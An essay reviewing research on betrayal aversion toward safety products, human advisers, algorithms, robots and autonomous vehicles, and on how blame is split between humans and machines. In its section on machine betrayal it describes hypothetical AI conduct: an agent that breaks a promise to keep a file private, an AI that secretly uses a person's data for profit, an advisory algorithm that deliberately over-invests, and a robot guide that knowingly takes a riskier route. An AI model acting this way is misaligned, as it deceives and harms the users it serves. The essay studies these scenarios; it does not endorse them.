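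For every 10,000 people at risk, 200 die with the weaker alarm and 101 die with the better one, including one whom the alarm itself kills. Choosing the weaker alarm therefore multiplies the risk by 1.98 and results in 99 more deaths to avoid a single betrayal. Most participants still chose it. In the 2003 studies, which used the same percentages for airbags and also asked about smoke alarms and vaccines, over two-thirds chose the riskier product. When Koehler and Gershoff removed the betrayal and asked people to choose between risks of 2% and 1.01%, most preferred the lower risk, so the participants evidently understood which number was smaller.

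The betrayal cost that would justify this choice is enormous. Let L be the loss from an ordinary death and B the additional loss when the alarm causes it. The expected losses are

weaker alarm: 0.02 × L

better alarm: 0.01 × L + 0.0001 × (L + B)

The weaker alarm is the better choice only if 0.0001 × B is greater than 0.0099 × L. B must therefore be more than 99 times L, so one death from faulty wiring would have to be worse than 100 ordinary fire deaths. In the six-country trust games, the corresponding figure was about a third of the material stake.

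It is hard to believe that two-thirds of people hold such values. An occupant who dies in an electrical fire may never learn what started it, and in any case doesn't live to resent the manufacturer. Only grieving relatives, or the occupant dreading such a death beforehand, could suffer the added harm of betrayal.

Dread is a more plausible explanation because it does not require anyone to treat one death as worse than a hundred others. Suppose an alarm that might start a fire makes the occupant uneasy every night, whether or not anything goes wrong, and that this unease counts as a fixed loss K. The better alarm's expected loss is then 0.0101 × L + K, and the weaker alarm is preferable if K exceeds 0.0099 × L. An occupant who prefers the weaker alarm would therefore find the unease at least as bad as roughly an extra 1% chance of dying in a fire, which is still a lot of unease.

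The two accounts differ on what would happen if engineers reduced the betrayal risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. A person whose B is 200 times L would switch to the better alarm, because the expected harm from betrayal would fall by 90%. A person with a fixed K might not switch until the manufacturer could guarantee that the wiring would never start a fire. Either account could explain a single choice made at one set of probabilities.

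Participants might also have doubted the 1% figure. Giving exact odds should remove the ambiguity aversion that complicates the trust games, but only for people who believe the odds. An alarm that starts fires sounds badly made, so a renter might reasonably wonder whether it has other faults. Anyone who suspected that the true risk was above 2% would have good reason to choose the weaker alarm, even if they didn't care about betrayal.

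A more general dislike of complications may also contribute. Researchers asked people recruited in a university medical center's cafeteria to choose between two hypothetical operations, and 51% picked the one with the higher risk of death because the other carried small risks of complications. They explained that the death risks were practically the same and that their choice avoided the complications. In follow-up surveys, between 39% and 51% made the same choice, and 49% did so even after stating whether they would rather live with each complication or die. These scenarios involved no broken promise, so part of the smoke-alarm result could likewise come from the question listing an additional thing that can go wrong. A control that gives only the totals, 2% and 1.01%, cannot rule this out, because it removes the additional item along with the betrayal.

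Participants also didn't have to sleep under either alarm. Researchers can't ethically expose them to a 2% risk of death, so hypothetical questions are hard to avoid, but such questions let participants express disapproval of a product without consequences for themselves.

### What weakens the effect

Gershoff and Koehler (2011), in *Safety First?*, investigated whether emotion drives these choices. They reasoned that the possibility of betrayal threatens the social order that lets people rely on safety measures, and so provokes a visceral reaction that overrides the comparison of risks. If so, anything that dampens the reaction should lead more people to choose the safer product. In five studies, they identified five factors that affected how strongly people avoided betrayal:

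- **Action or omission.** People minded a betrayal less when the harm came from something the product failed to do instead of something it did.
- **Imagery.** Introducing positive imagery made people more willing to choose the safer product.
- **Risk graphics.** Visual representations of the risks had the same effect.
- **Who bears the risk.** People were less averse to betrayal when choosing for somebody else than when choosing for themselves.
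- **Thinking style.** According to ABA Journal's *‘Betrayal Effect’ Leads Consumers to Reject Safer Products, Law Prof Finds*, participants who scored higher on a personality test for intuitive thinking were the most likely to avoid the safer product.

The imagery result is the best evidence for the emotional explanation. A pleasant picture contains no information about the odds, so it should not affect someone who is simply weighing two risks. The thinking-style result is weaker evidence because the researchers could not assign people a thinking style. Intuitive thinkers may feel betrayal more keenly, or they may just pay less attention to percentages.

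Risk graphics could work through emotion or through understanding. Readers can easily take "an additional 0.01%" to mean "it might kill me", whereas a picture of 10,000 people can show the one death an alarm causes beside the 100 lives it saves. *Icon arrays reduce concern over COVID-19 vaccine side effects* reports a later randomised experiment with 1,052 people, in which pictures reduced concern about very rare side effects. Some participants had to scroll through a million dots to see a single red one, which stood for a side effect. But less concern does not necessarily mean less betrayal aversion, because a vaccine's side effects are not always the harm it is meant to prevent.

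People are less averse to betrayal when they choose for someone else, even though most would feel terrible about recommending an airbag that killed a friend. This fits the emotional account if people can consider a risk to somebody else more calmly. It also suggests that officials who choose safety equipment for the public may underestimate how strongly the public will object to it. Gershoff and Koehler warn policymakers that people may be emotionally repelled by the option that is safest overall, and may put themselves at greater risk to avoid it.

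This result complicates a popular explanation of vaccine refusal. The Skeptical OB argues that parents refuse vaccines for their children because they are horrified by the small chance that the vaccine will cause an injury. But in the experiment, the effect was weaker when people chose for someone else, as parents do. Parents may be an exception because they are choosing for their own child rather than a stranger. They may also refuse because they don't want to be the ones who caused the injury.

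### Harm by action and harm by omission

People generally judge harm caused by action more severely than equal harm caused by inaction. In vaccine decisions, this is called omission bias, which *Predictors of Vaccine Hesitancy* describes as preferring a passive risk, such as remaining unvaccinated, to a risk taken through action. A parent with this bias would accept a greater danger from disease than from a vaccine even if trust did not affect the decision. Refusal of real vaccines is therefore poor evidence of betrayal aversion unless researchers can separate it from omission bias.

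Koehler and Gershoff partly avoided this problem by making participants choose between two airbags or two alarms, so nobody could escape responsibility by doing nothing. But one product still harms by action and the other by omission. The better smoke alarm occasionally kills someone, while the weaker one fails to prevent more of the deaths caused by fires. If people dislike active harm from any source, they will prefer the weaker alarm, so a broken promise of protection isn't needed to explain their choice.

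The additional people who died with the weaker alarm had also trusted an alarm to protect them. Setting aside the better alarm's electrical fault, 100 of the 200 deaths with the weaker alarm would not have occurred with the better one. If betrayal meant any failure to provide the protection people expected, the weaker alarm would involve more betrayal. Participants apparently attributed those additional deaths to the ordinary limits of a mediocre product and reacted most strongly to the one death that the better alarm caused.

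The finding that an omission weakens the effect can support either explanation. People may feel less betrayed by a safety product that fails to act than by one that causes harm, or they may object only to active harm, whether or not it involves betrayal. A modified version of the apartment question could help decide between these explanations. Both apartments would have alarms with reliable wiring, but the one with the 1% risk would also contain a clock radio that can start fires, adding another 0.01% risk. The total risk and the active harm would be unchanged, but the device that caused the fire would not be a safety product. If most renters still chose the apartment with the 2% risk, betrayal would not be needed to explain their choice.

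This objection applies less to the punishment studies. The guard and the passer-by both steal, so omission bias can't explain why people think the guard deserves a longer sentence. A duty to protect appears to increase punishment, but it is less clear from the choice studies whether such a duty makes people avoid a product.

Omission bias may affect what manufacturers decide to sell. DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban note in *The Omission Strategy* that people condemn omissions less harshly than actions even when the intentions are the same, and propose that people choose omissions to avoid punishment. They tested this with an economic game in which one participant could take money from another either by acting or by failing to act, and varied whether a third party could punish the taker. If companies respond to blame similarly, a carmaker may prefer a mediocre airbag that never kills anyone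 to a better one that very occasionally does. More people would die in crashes with the mediocre airbag, but each death would be harder to connect to the company.

### Vaccines and the source of the risk

*Vaccine Hesitancy and Betrayal Aversion* (2022) reports an experiment that tested whether people care who is responsible for a betrayal. The researchers ran it in March 2021, when the United States was rolling out its first COVID-19 vaccines, with 888 US residents recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They registered their plan in advance, which limits the scope for choosing a favourable analysis afterwards. Participants read short scenarios about vaccination that attributed the risk of betrayal to different sources, and the researchers measured their willingness to be vaccinated.

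Over a third of the participants were betrayal averse. Acceptance of the vaccine fell by 8% to 26%, depending on the source of the betrayal, and fell most in scenarios that attributed the risk to scientists or the government. Standard measures of vaccine hesitancy did not capture this aversion, so a health agency that relies on them could overlook an important reason for refusal.

The differences between sources are hard to explain by omission bias alone. Getting vaccinated is an action in every scenario, so someone who only dislikes active harm has no obvious reason to mind the harm more when scientists are responsible. The results make more sense if people are reacting to a breach of trust by those whose job is to protect them. They are also consistent with the 2003 airbag study, which linked the emotions of broken trust to a perceived breakdown in social order.

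Participants might, however, have been doubting the stated odds rather than showing betrayal aversion. A person who hears that the government is the source of a risk may suspect that officials are understating it, especially during a bitter political argument about vaccines. The percentages are also based on what people recruited online said they would do, and some who were unwilling in a scenario may still have been vaccinated.

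The researchers also tested a persuasive message, which was otherwise effective but did not reduce betrayal aversion. In Gershoff and Koehler's experiments, by contrast, risk graphics and positive imagery did weaken the effect. The message may have addressed worries about the disease or the vaccine without giving people a reason to trust the institutions responsible for the vaccine. Better information about the size of the risk may not be enough for people who object to those institutions.

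## Whether a machine can betray

Many people shun an airbag that is safer overall if it might itself kill them, yet most philosophers who write about trust would say that an airbag can't betray anyone. Several say the same of robots and AI systems, which they think can only disappoint. If the public agreed, an injury from an autonomous system wouldn't feel like a betrayal, except perhaps by its maker. Few experiments have tested whether people feel betrayed by machines. In the most direct one, people avoided a human adviser who might act against their interests but not an algorithm that might do the same, which is hard to reconcile with how people react to airbags.

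### The argument that machines only disappoint

The argument has three premises:

1. Betrayal requires trust, and not mere reliance.
2. Trust requires a trustee with a will or with commitments.
3. A machine has neither.

If all three are true, nobody can trust a machine in the full sense, and no machine can betray anybody.

Baier distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them, and later authors applied the distinction to machines. Ryan (2020) does so in detail in *In AI We Trust*. Ryan thinks the failures of AI are annoying but are not betrayals, just like a computer that won't start, a lift that is out of order, or a dog that tears up the couch when left alone.

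Some theorists treat trust as a prediction that the other party will do what is expected. People can make such predictions about AI, but Ryan regards this as reliance rather than trust. Women who work for a sexist employer may correctly predict that he will treat them well because he fears legal sanctions, and still not trust him. Other theorists, including Baier, require good will, which Ryan says an AI system lacks because nothing matters to it. A third group requires a trustee who ought to do what people count on them to do and can answer for failing. Ryan argues that only the people and organisations behind an AI system can meet this requirement.

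*Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) applies similar reasoning to hospitals. A clinician may care about a patient, but the paper denies that a diagnostic system has any motive to act in the patient's interests. Wacquez and colleagues add that betrayal involves the pursuit of self-interest, so a robot that malfunctions, or that people have overestimated, has not betrayed anyone.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the technology. Ryan discusses only narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, so the argument does not automatically cover general-purpose software agents. Suppose an agent tells its user that it will keep a file private and then sends the file to somebody else. Hawley ties trust to commitments, and the agent has at least produced the words of a commitment. A defender of the argument can reply that a commitment requires someone who can be held accountable for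 breaking it, and that this person is still the developer.

### Ways around the argument

The distinction between being betrayed and being let down complicates the first premise. Baier wrote that trusting people can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed", and *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* says that most later philosophers have ignored being let down. A journal editor whose author misses a deadline may feel let down. If the author finishes the paper and sends it to a rival journal, the editor may feel betrayed, because the arrangement required loyalty. On this view, even a machine that people could trust would betray them only if it owed them loyalty. An airbag that explodes would not betray anyone, but a financial adviser who secretly favours investments that pay a commission would betray the client.

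In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen instead rejects the second premise. Climbers who trust a rope have stopped wondering whether it will hold. Nguyen considers this a genuine form of trust, through which people make outside objects part of their agency. If the rope breaks, the climbers feel betrayed, much as people feel betrayed by their own trembling hands or failing memory, although the rope deserves no moral criticism.

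This account describes the shock of a passenger whose driverless taxi swerves off the road after a hundred uneventful rides. It is less useful for explaining why people refuse a product in advance. A shopper comparing two airbags is still asking whether they are reliable, and so does not yet have an unquestioning attitude that a failure could violate. At most, the shopper might dread a failure that comes after they have stopped questioning the airbag.

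A simpler reply is that people can feel betrayed by a machine even if it cannot betray them. Paaßen and colleagues ask what it would mean to feel betrayed by a car, but a driver can get angry at a car without answering that question. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) defends speaking of trust in AI partly because people assign intentions to AI models, even though the models are tools. The betrayal cost B is psychological, so it can influence a purchase even if "betrayal" is the wrong word for a machine's failure.

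But some people seem to accept the philosophers' distinction. In interviews for *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants considered an AI that reveals, after many years, that it has been using a person's information to improve itself and increase profit. Six called this good, six called it bad, and 15 had mixed feelings. Those who objected mostly worried about consent or how the AI used the data, and five participants thought the user should have known better. Nobody described the AI as disloyal, although the researchers had written the scenario to depict a betrayal.

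People who feel betrayed by a machine may also be reacting to its maker. Nguyen reports Sanford Goldberg's view that someone who feels betrayed by a broken phone is really reacting to the company that made it. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, describes a related proposal by Philip Nickel, in which people trust a medical AI system to serve its purpose but blame its designer if it fails. Ryan also allows that people can trust the company, and worries that calling the software trustworthy lets the company avoid responsibility.

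The essay *AI and Trust* predicts that users will think of a conversational AI as a friend and forget the powerful corporation behind it. If so, they might feel betrayed by the software itself, or might not notice that a betrayal was possible.

### The same advice from a person and an algorithm

In *Till Tech Do Us Part*, Kormylo, Adjerid, Ball and colleagues (2025) tested whether people avoid an algorithm that might act against them, just as they avoid a person who might. Kormylo's doctoral thesis, *A Jagged Little Pill* (2023), contains an earlier version that describes the experiment in detail.

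The 275 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and played an investment game for real money. They began with 1,000 points, worth $5, and could buy a risky asset in each of 40 rounds. Its price tended to rise in a good market and fall in a bad one. The market had a 35% chance of switching between rounds, so recent prices were a useful but imperfect guide. In every round, participants could decide how much to invest or leave the decision to an adviser.

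Some participants had a human adviser, an MBA student called Brandon, who joined the Zoom call in professional dress. The others had an algorithm, shown only as a graphic. Both gave the same advice, which was calculated by a computer and, in Brandon's case, merely submitted by him. In simulations, this advice earned returns 65% higher on average than those of volunteers who had chosen for themselves, so participants had a good financial reason to use either adviser.

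After ten rounds, one group read a betrayal warning, which explained that the adviser, human or algorithm, earned money according to how often it invested and would occasionally over-invest on purpose. Another group read that the adviser occasionally made accidental errors. Both groups read that the problem increased their risk and accounted for a small proportion of past losses. A control group read neither warning. Before the warnings, participants had used the human in 55.6% of rounds and the algorithm in 56.9%. The table gives the figures for the remaining 30 rounds.

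| Warning | Use of the human adviser | Use of the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 40.6% |
| Accidental error | 45.2% | 48.9% |
| Betrayal | 29.1% | 46.2% |

The betrayal warning reduced use of the human adviser by 16 percentage points, or more than a third. The error warning had no such effect, so participants were not simply avoiding an imperfect adviser. Use of the algorithm did not fall after either warning. The researchers had expected it to fall too, but by less than use of the human adviser.

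This doesn't rule out betrayal aversion toward the algorithm. The betrayal warning raised use of the algorithm by an estimated 5.5 points, but the reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 19. A fall half as large as the one for the human is therefore possible. The difference between the effects for the human and the algorithm was significant at the 5% level in the simplest analysis, but only at the 10% level after adjustment for participants' characteristics.

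Use of the algorithm also seemed to drop just after the betrayal warning, but it recovered by the tenth round that followed, whereas use of the human stayed low throughout. Kormylo interprets the drop as a brief fear of algorithmic betrayal. The drop was slight, and over those ten rounds as a whole, estimated use of the algorithm was less than one point below its level in the control group.

Participants who read the betrayal warning about Brandon earned $2.15 less than the control group's average of $10.29. Part of that difference may be due to chance, because the estimate is imprecise (p = 0.07) and participants who read the error warning about him earned $1.50 less than the control group even though they used him just as often.

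In a questionnaire afterwards, participants rated on a five-point scale whether they would feel betrayed if they lost money with the adviser's help. The betrayal warning raised the average from 2.7 to 3.6 for the human adviser. For the algorithm, the average was 3.1 without a warning and 2.8 with the betrayal warning. People could evidently feel betrayed by an algorithm that lost them money, but learning that it would over-invest on purpose did not increase that feeling.

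A second experiment used 123 students at Virginia Tech, a different human adviser and no error warning. The students knew that the laboratory prohibits deception, which gave them more reason to believe what they read. The betrayal warning reduced use of the human from 42% to 30%, while use of the algorithm rose from 31% to 38%. Neither change was significant at the 5% level, but the difference between them was. Only 48 students had the human adviser, so this experiment is better evidence of a difference between the advisers than of the size of the warning's effect on use of the human.

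Participants may have avoided Brandon because they expected lower returns from his advice, and not because betrayal by a person would hurt more. Someone who over-invests for personal gain might be dishonest in other ways that the warning doesn't mention, while participants may have assumed that over-investing was the algorithm's only fault.

### Trust games with machines

In *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?*, Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo (2025) had participants play a trust game with either a human or a machine that made each choice as often as humans do. Participants trusted the machine more, even though the type of partner did not affect their beliefs about what the partner would do or their attitudes to unknown odds. Software that analyses facial expressions detected more anger towards human partners while participants were deciding, before any betrayal had occurred.

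These results support the view that people are averse to being betrayed by other people, and they suggest that this aversion is weaker when no human can betray them. But the machine only copied the frequency of human choices, which makes it closer to a lottery than to a system that weighs options. The result may not apply to a software agent that appears to have plans of its own. The anger measure is also indirect, since the software may classify a frown of concentration as anger.

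In another experiment, with 3,552 participants, people trusted less when ChatGPT made the decision. This is compatible with the apparently opposite result from Delle Foglie and colleagues, who kept expectations about the partner equal. People facing ChatGPT might expect less generosity or have little idea what it will do. Refusing to trust a stranger can also feel like an insult, and few people worry about insulting ChatGPT. Any of these could reduce trust without fear of betrayal.

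### Robots that offend or take risks

Participants may react more strongly to a machine that behaves like a person. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* describes a study in *Science Robotics* in which 50 men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a humanoid robot. One version made eye contact, nodded and gestured, while another said the same words without moving. After they had talked pleasantly and made decisions together, Pepper began to interrupt, reason illogically and go off topic.

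Trust fell faster and further with the expressive version of the robot. When it misbehaved, the researchers recorded more activity in brain regions associated with social reasoning and a rise in oxytocin, a hormone often linked to bonding. In this study, however, higher oxytocin levels went with declining trust and less willingness to follow the robot's advice. The researchers suggest that participants experienced the failures as interpersonal violations rather than technical faults.

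The study shows that social behaviour can make a robot's mistakes more damaging, but it is weaker evidence of betrayal. Pepper gained nothing by interrupting people, and interrupting is usually rude rather than treacherous. Activity in a brain region used for social reasoning could reflect embarrassment or an attempt to understand what the robot was doing. The experiment also compared two robots, so it can't establish whether people would have reacted more strongly to a human.

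*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to betrayal by varying the reason for a harm. Its 44 participants, all students, each carried out two simulated military missions with a guide who was supposed to detect explosives. The guide was a virtual human soldier for half of them and a virtual four-legged robot for the rest. During each mission, an explosion startled the participant but caused no injury. In one mission, the guide then explained that its sensor had been too weak. In the other, it said that it had knowingly taken the riskier route to save time.

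Participants rated the guide's ability, integrity and benevolence (its concern for their interests) from 1 to 5. After the explosion, the average benevolence rating was 3.1 in the mission with the sensor error and 3.2 in the mission with the deliberate choice. Explaining the error raised the rating to 3.8, whereas explaining the choice lowered it to 2.7. The pattern was the same for the human and the robot guide, and both received the same average benevolence rating after the choice.

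People can therefore judge a robot by its apparent intentions, at least in a simulation. Participants said they were somewhat less willing to take a guide on another mission after a deliberate choice than after an error, but the difference was not significant. With only 22 people per guide, the study could also have missed a moderate difference between the human and the robot. Kox and colleagues point out that both guides were on-screen characters with little opportunity to interact, which may have made them seem more alike.

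### Why airbags but not algorithms

People seem to fear betrayal by safety products such as airbags but not by an investment algorithm, even though neither has a human will and the philosophical argument applies equally to both. Three explanations are plausible: contact with a person, the danger of physical harm, and the presence of an identifiable firm. The table compares the main cases.

| Source of the betrayal | Contact with a person | Physical harm | Maker or firm in view | Betrayal aversion |
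|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human financial adviser | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Financial algorithm | No | No | No | Not found |
| Airbag | No | Yes | Implied | Strong, if the choices measure it |

Contact with a person could explain why participants reacted differently to Brandon and the algorithm. Kormylo suggests that meeting an adviser builds a social connection, which increases trust and therefore concern about betrayal. The expressive version of Pepper had a similar disadvantage, and there was no difference between the human and robot guides, with whom participants could hardly interact. But the effect also occurs with airbags, which involve no social contact, so such contact cannot be necessary. A next step would be to give the investment algorithm a face and a voice and repeat the betrayal warning, which none of these studies did.

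Unlike the two financial advisers, the airbag can cause physical harm. Kormylo cautions that algorithms may still provoke fear of betrayal when physical safety is at risk, and suggests studying devices that direct traffic or dispatch emergency services. Kormylo also proposes that betrayal aversion depends on the size of the harm and the depth of the relationship. If so, a possible death might provoke strong betrayal aversion even though people have almost no relationship with an airbag, while losing a few dollars would not. The military simulation involved pretend physical danger, but it had no condition without danger and mainly measured what participants thought of the guide. No one has tested whether people would refuse an algorithm that might deliberately trade their safety for profit.

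The third explanation is that the betrayal warning did not name a company. It said that such algorithms are designed to earn revenue, but not who would receive the money, so participants had only software to blame. People associate an airbag with a carmaker and the agencies that approved it, and people in the vaccine experiment reacted most strongly when scientists or the government were the source of the risk. If people feel betrayed by institutions rather than by the technology itself, they might react much more strongly to an algorithm with a company's name on it.

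*AI-washing* (2025) provides indirect support. About 400 participants judged a firm that did or did not use AI, and that told the truth or lied about it. Feelings of betrayal averaged 5.51 when the firm secretly used AI and 4.37 when it truthfully said that it did not. A firm that openly used AI scored 5.06, so concealment accounts for about 0.45 of the 1.14-point gap and the use of AI for the rest. People can evidently feel betrayed by a firm over its use of AI, but the study did not measure whether anyone would refuse a product.

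Differences in method may matter as much as any of these explanations. Participants who answered the airbag questions made one hypothetical choice, whereas those in the investment game played 30 paid rounds and could see how the algorithm performed after the warning. People who are uneasy about an algorithm at first may relax when nothing terrible happens, which is consistent with the early dip. Buyers can't watch an airbag perform repeatedly, since it may deploy only once. The airbag results may also reflect a dislike of active harm or of added complications, in which case there is less betrayal aversion to explain.

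Researchers could test the role of the firm with a small change to the investment game. All participants would use the same algorithm and read the same betrayal warning, but half would learn the name of a company that profits when the algorithm over-invests. If use fell only in that half, a visible firm would be enough to produce the effect, even without a human adviser or physical danger. Physical harm is harder to test because researchers would probably have to ask about hypothetical driverless taxis, and the answers would share many of the weaknesses of the smoke-alarm studies.

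## Blame and punishment when a machine and a human cause the same harm

Few experiments test whether people feel betrayed by a machine, but many measure how much they blame one. Researchers typically describe the same accident to all participants, tell some that a person caused it and others that a machine did, and compare how much blame each group assigns. A blame asymmetry is a difference between the groups in either direction. After sudden road accidents, people usually blame the machine somewhat more. The difference tends to vanish or reverse when people know more about the accident, when a human shares control, or when the harm is deliberate. Broken trust might contribute, but other explanations fit most of the results at least as well.

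### One crash, three comparisons

Suppose glare from a mirrored building hides a pedestrian from a self-driving taxi, which hits her and breaks her leg. A commuter reads about the crash and from then on takes only taxis with human drivers, although self-driving taxis have fewer accidents. This is algorithm aversion, a preference for a human over an algorithm that performs as well or better. It differs from blame, because the commuter may have no opinion about who was at fault.

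A juror in the pedestrian's lawsuit shows a blame asymmetry by assigning 60% of the fault to the self-driving taxi when they would have assigned it 45% if a person had been driving.

Betrayal aversion depends on broken trust, whether a human or a machine was driving. The pedestrian might mind her broken leg more if the company had promised that its taxis could cope with glare, but a company could make the same promise about its human drivers.

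Experiments on blame asymmetry vary whether the driver is a human or a machine, and their scenarios usually don't mention promises. Attributing the results to betrayal therefore requires assuming that participants already trusted machines more than human drivers.

### What 967 judges decided

In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) asked 967 American and Canadian judges at judicial conferences to consider a taxi crash in which glare misled either a human driver or a self-driving car's sensors. The same company owned both kinds of taxi, and the judges read that self-driving and human-driven cars had similar accident rates.

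In the first study, 531 judges divided the fault between a taxi and a pedestrian who was jaywalking and had glanced at her phone. On average, they assigned 52% to the self-driving taxi and 43% to the human-driven one. This nine-point gap can decide a case, because in these judges' states a pedestrian who is more than half at fault recovers nothing. On a claim of $10,000, a taxi company with 52% of the fault would pay $5,200, and one with 43% would pay nothing. Sixty-seven percent of judges put at least half of the fault on the self-driving taxi, enough for the pedestrian to recover something, compared with 51% for the human-driven taxi.

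The gap also varied with the human driver. Judges in Minnesota and Texas assigned a human driver 39% of the fault when called Brad, 43% when called DeShawn and 47% when called Bonnie, compared with 52% for the self-driving car. The car's share was significantly higher than Brad's and DeShawn's but not Bonnie's, although the three human drivers' shares did not differ significantly from one another.

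In the second study, the taxi had hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and the company had accepted full liability. Another 436 judges only had to set damages for pain and suffering, and about a fifth of them gave no figure. The injuries were described in identical words, but the average award was $330,000 against the self-driving taxi and $256,000 against the human-driven one. The median was $100,000 in both cases, so the typical judge was not much harsher on the machine. The averages differed because fewer judges awarded nothing when the taxi drove itself (6%, compared with 13% when a person drove) and somewhat more awarded a million dollars or more (13% against 9%).

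This result is more surprising than the one about fault, because compensation is supposed to depend on the injury. Rachlinski and Wistrich suggest that the judges may have seen the same injury as more serious when a machine caused it, and they list six biases that could explain this. These include betrayal aversion, a preference for what is natural, algorithm aversion, and how easily people remember news of driverless crashes. Judges may also have pictured a harder impact from the machine, since human drivers often brake at the last moment, or they may have used compensation to punish the company.

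A much larger experiment in South Korea could show whether both results hold among the general public. Cho and colleagues registered the study, *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability* (2026), in December 2025 and finished collecting data from 6,200 adults in March 2026. Each participant divided the fault and set damages for pain and suffering in six road accidents. The registry entry, last updated at the end of March, contains no results from the main study. A pilot with 300 people found some bias against autonomous vehicles in fault but none in damages. If the full study finds the same, the higher awards may be specific to judges or to the American case.

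### What people know about the accident

Details about how a crash happened, which a court would hear as evidence, can remove the difference in blame between a machine and a human. Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, asked 2,647 people about a collision at a busy intersection that injured the driver of another car. At first, the description left it unclear who was at fault, and participants rated the self-driving car's blame at 64.0 out of 100 and a human taxi driver's at 59.8.

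Participants then learned five more facts, which the researchers varied at random: whether the driver or car had hit the other car intentionally, had wanted to, could have foreseen the crash, was good at driving, and had tried to prevent it. Average blame rose to 73, and the difference between human and machine disappeared. Without these details, participants may have made different assumptions about the two, perhaps that the car had malfunctioned and that the driver had a momentary lapse. But some of the added facts were strange, such as a self-driving car wanting to crash, and could have distracted participants from whether a human or a machine was driving.

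Participants also blamed parties other than the car or its driver. They gave the taxi company 68.4 points of blame when the car drove itself and 34.8 when a person drove, a gap eight times as large as the initial one between the car and the driver. They gave the car's programmer 70.9 and its manufacturer 65.7, but the human driver's instructor only 21.1. They rated each party on a separate scale, so they could blame the company more without blaming the car less. They even blamed the injured driver slightly more after a collision with a self-driving car (26.3 against 20.9), which is hard to attribute to any breach of trust by the victim.

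In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (2023), Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues at Cardiff University found that whether people blame the machine or the human more depends on the kind of accident. They asked 206 people in the UK to imagine being passengers in six incidents, such as a child running out from between parked cars. They described the driver as either an advanced autonomous system or an experienced human, both with an impeccable safety record. Participants blamed the system more in five of the six incidents, though not when the outcome was only a near miss. They blamed the human more in the sixth, where the vehicle was passing a stopped bus when pedestrians crossed in front of it.

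The researchers suggest that people expect computers to react quickly and humans to read a situation. An experienced driver, for example, should know that passengers often cross the road after getting off a bus. A second experiment, with 200 people, tested this explanation by varying the strength of the warning signs. In the strong-warning version of one scenario, a pedestrian stood facing the road and looked both ways before stepping out. In the weak-warning version, the pedestrian faced away from the road and stepped backwards into it. Participants blamed the machine more when the warnings were weak and the human more when the warnings were strong. The evidence for this reversal was only moderately strong (p = 0.032), but the pattern fits the bus scenario.

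In the first Cardiff experiment, prior trust in autonomous vehicles had almost no correlation with blame for the machine (between −0.05 and 0.07), although it strongly predicted trust in the system after the accident (about 0.6). If people blamed the machine because it had betrayed them, those who trusted autonomous vehicles most beforehand should have blamed it most. With 103 participants in this group and a single rating of prior trust, the experiment could have missed a weak relationship but probably not a strong one.

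### The same bias in language models

In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared people's judgments with those that the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave in 2023. They wrote a new story so that the models could not repeat published answers. In it, a supermarket's delivery vehicle swerves to avoid a car that suddenly changes lane, loses control and kills a pedestrian. On a blame scale from 1 to 10, 259 Chinese participants gave an average of 6.73 when the vehicle drove itself and 5.24 when a person drove. GPT-4 gave 6.72 and 3.80, and GPT-3.5 gave 6.38 and 5.35.

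The human participants blamed the machine more, but rated their negative feelings about the crash practically the same in both versions (7.38 for the machine and 7.43 for the human). This counts against betrayal as the cause of the extra blame, since betrayal is supposed to make a harm more painful. In an earlier Chinese experiment by Liu and Du, however, people reported more blame and stronger negative feelings when an automated system caused a death.

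The wording of the question may explain part of the difference. Participants who read about a human rated "the driver", while the others rated the automated system and its manufacturer together, so they could blame a company as well as a machine. In another of the studies, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated a driverless car without its manufacturer. GPT-3.5 found the car less responsible than a human driver in all four accidents and GPT-4 did so in two, often with the explanation that developers should share the responsibility. But Americans in earlier experiments by Hidalgo and colleagues held the driverless car more responsible in the same four accidents, so the wording is unlikely to explain all of the bias in people.

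### Sharing the work with a machine

*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) examined how people assign blame when a human and a machine both contribute to a harm. Its three studies, with 628 participants, used cases from driving, medicine and the military in which the human and the machine each acted autonomously. Participants put more blame on whichever had broken a norm, and the effect was the same for humans and machines. In the third study, the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

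Awad, Levine and colleagues, in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, studied cars in which one party drives and the other monitors and can take over. In some stories, the driver steered correctly, but the monitor intervened and swerved into a pedestrian. Participants mainly blamed the monitor, whether human or machine. In other stories, both made a mistake: the driver headed for the pedestrian and the monitor failed to step in. Participants then blamed the human more, by a gap that ranged from about 17 points out of 100 in two studies to less than 3 in another.

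Participants blamed the machine's side, meaning the car or its maker, less when a human was present. They gave it 75.6 points of blame when a fully automated car killed the pedestrian, but 59.5 when the machine made the same mistake with a human monitor on board. Awad and colleagues therefore worry that juries will be too lenient towards the makers of shared-control cars, and suggest national safety rules instead. Rachlinski and Wistrich worry instead that courts will impose too much liability on autonomous vehicles. Both could be right, because their experiments involve different vehicles.

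Office work shows a similar pattern. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies of bank lending that described a two-member team that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. The stories did not reveal which member was at fault. Participants gave the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the other member was an AI system than when it was a second person. They did this even when they imagined themselves as the human, which gave them a motive to blame the AI.

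The researchers attribute the effect to autonomy. People seem to see the AI as working within limits set by others, which leaves the human as the one who could have questioned or overruled it. In the second study, differences in perceived autonomy statistically accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points. However, participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have adjusted their autonomy ratings to fit that judgement.

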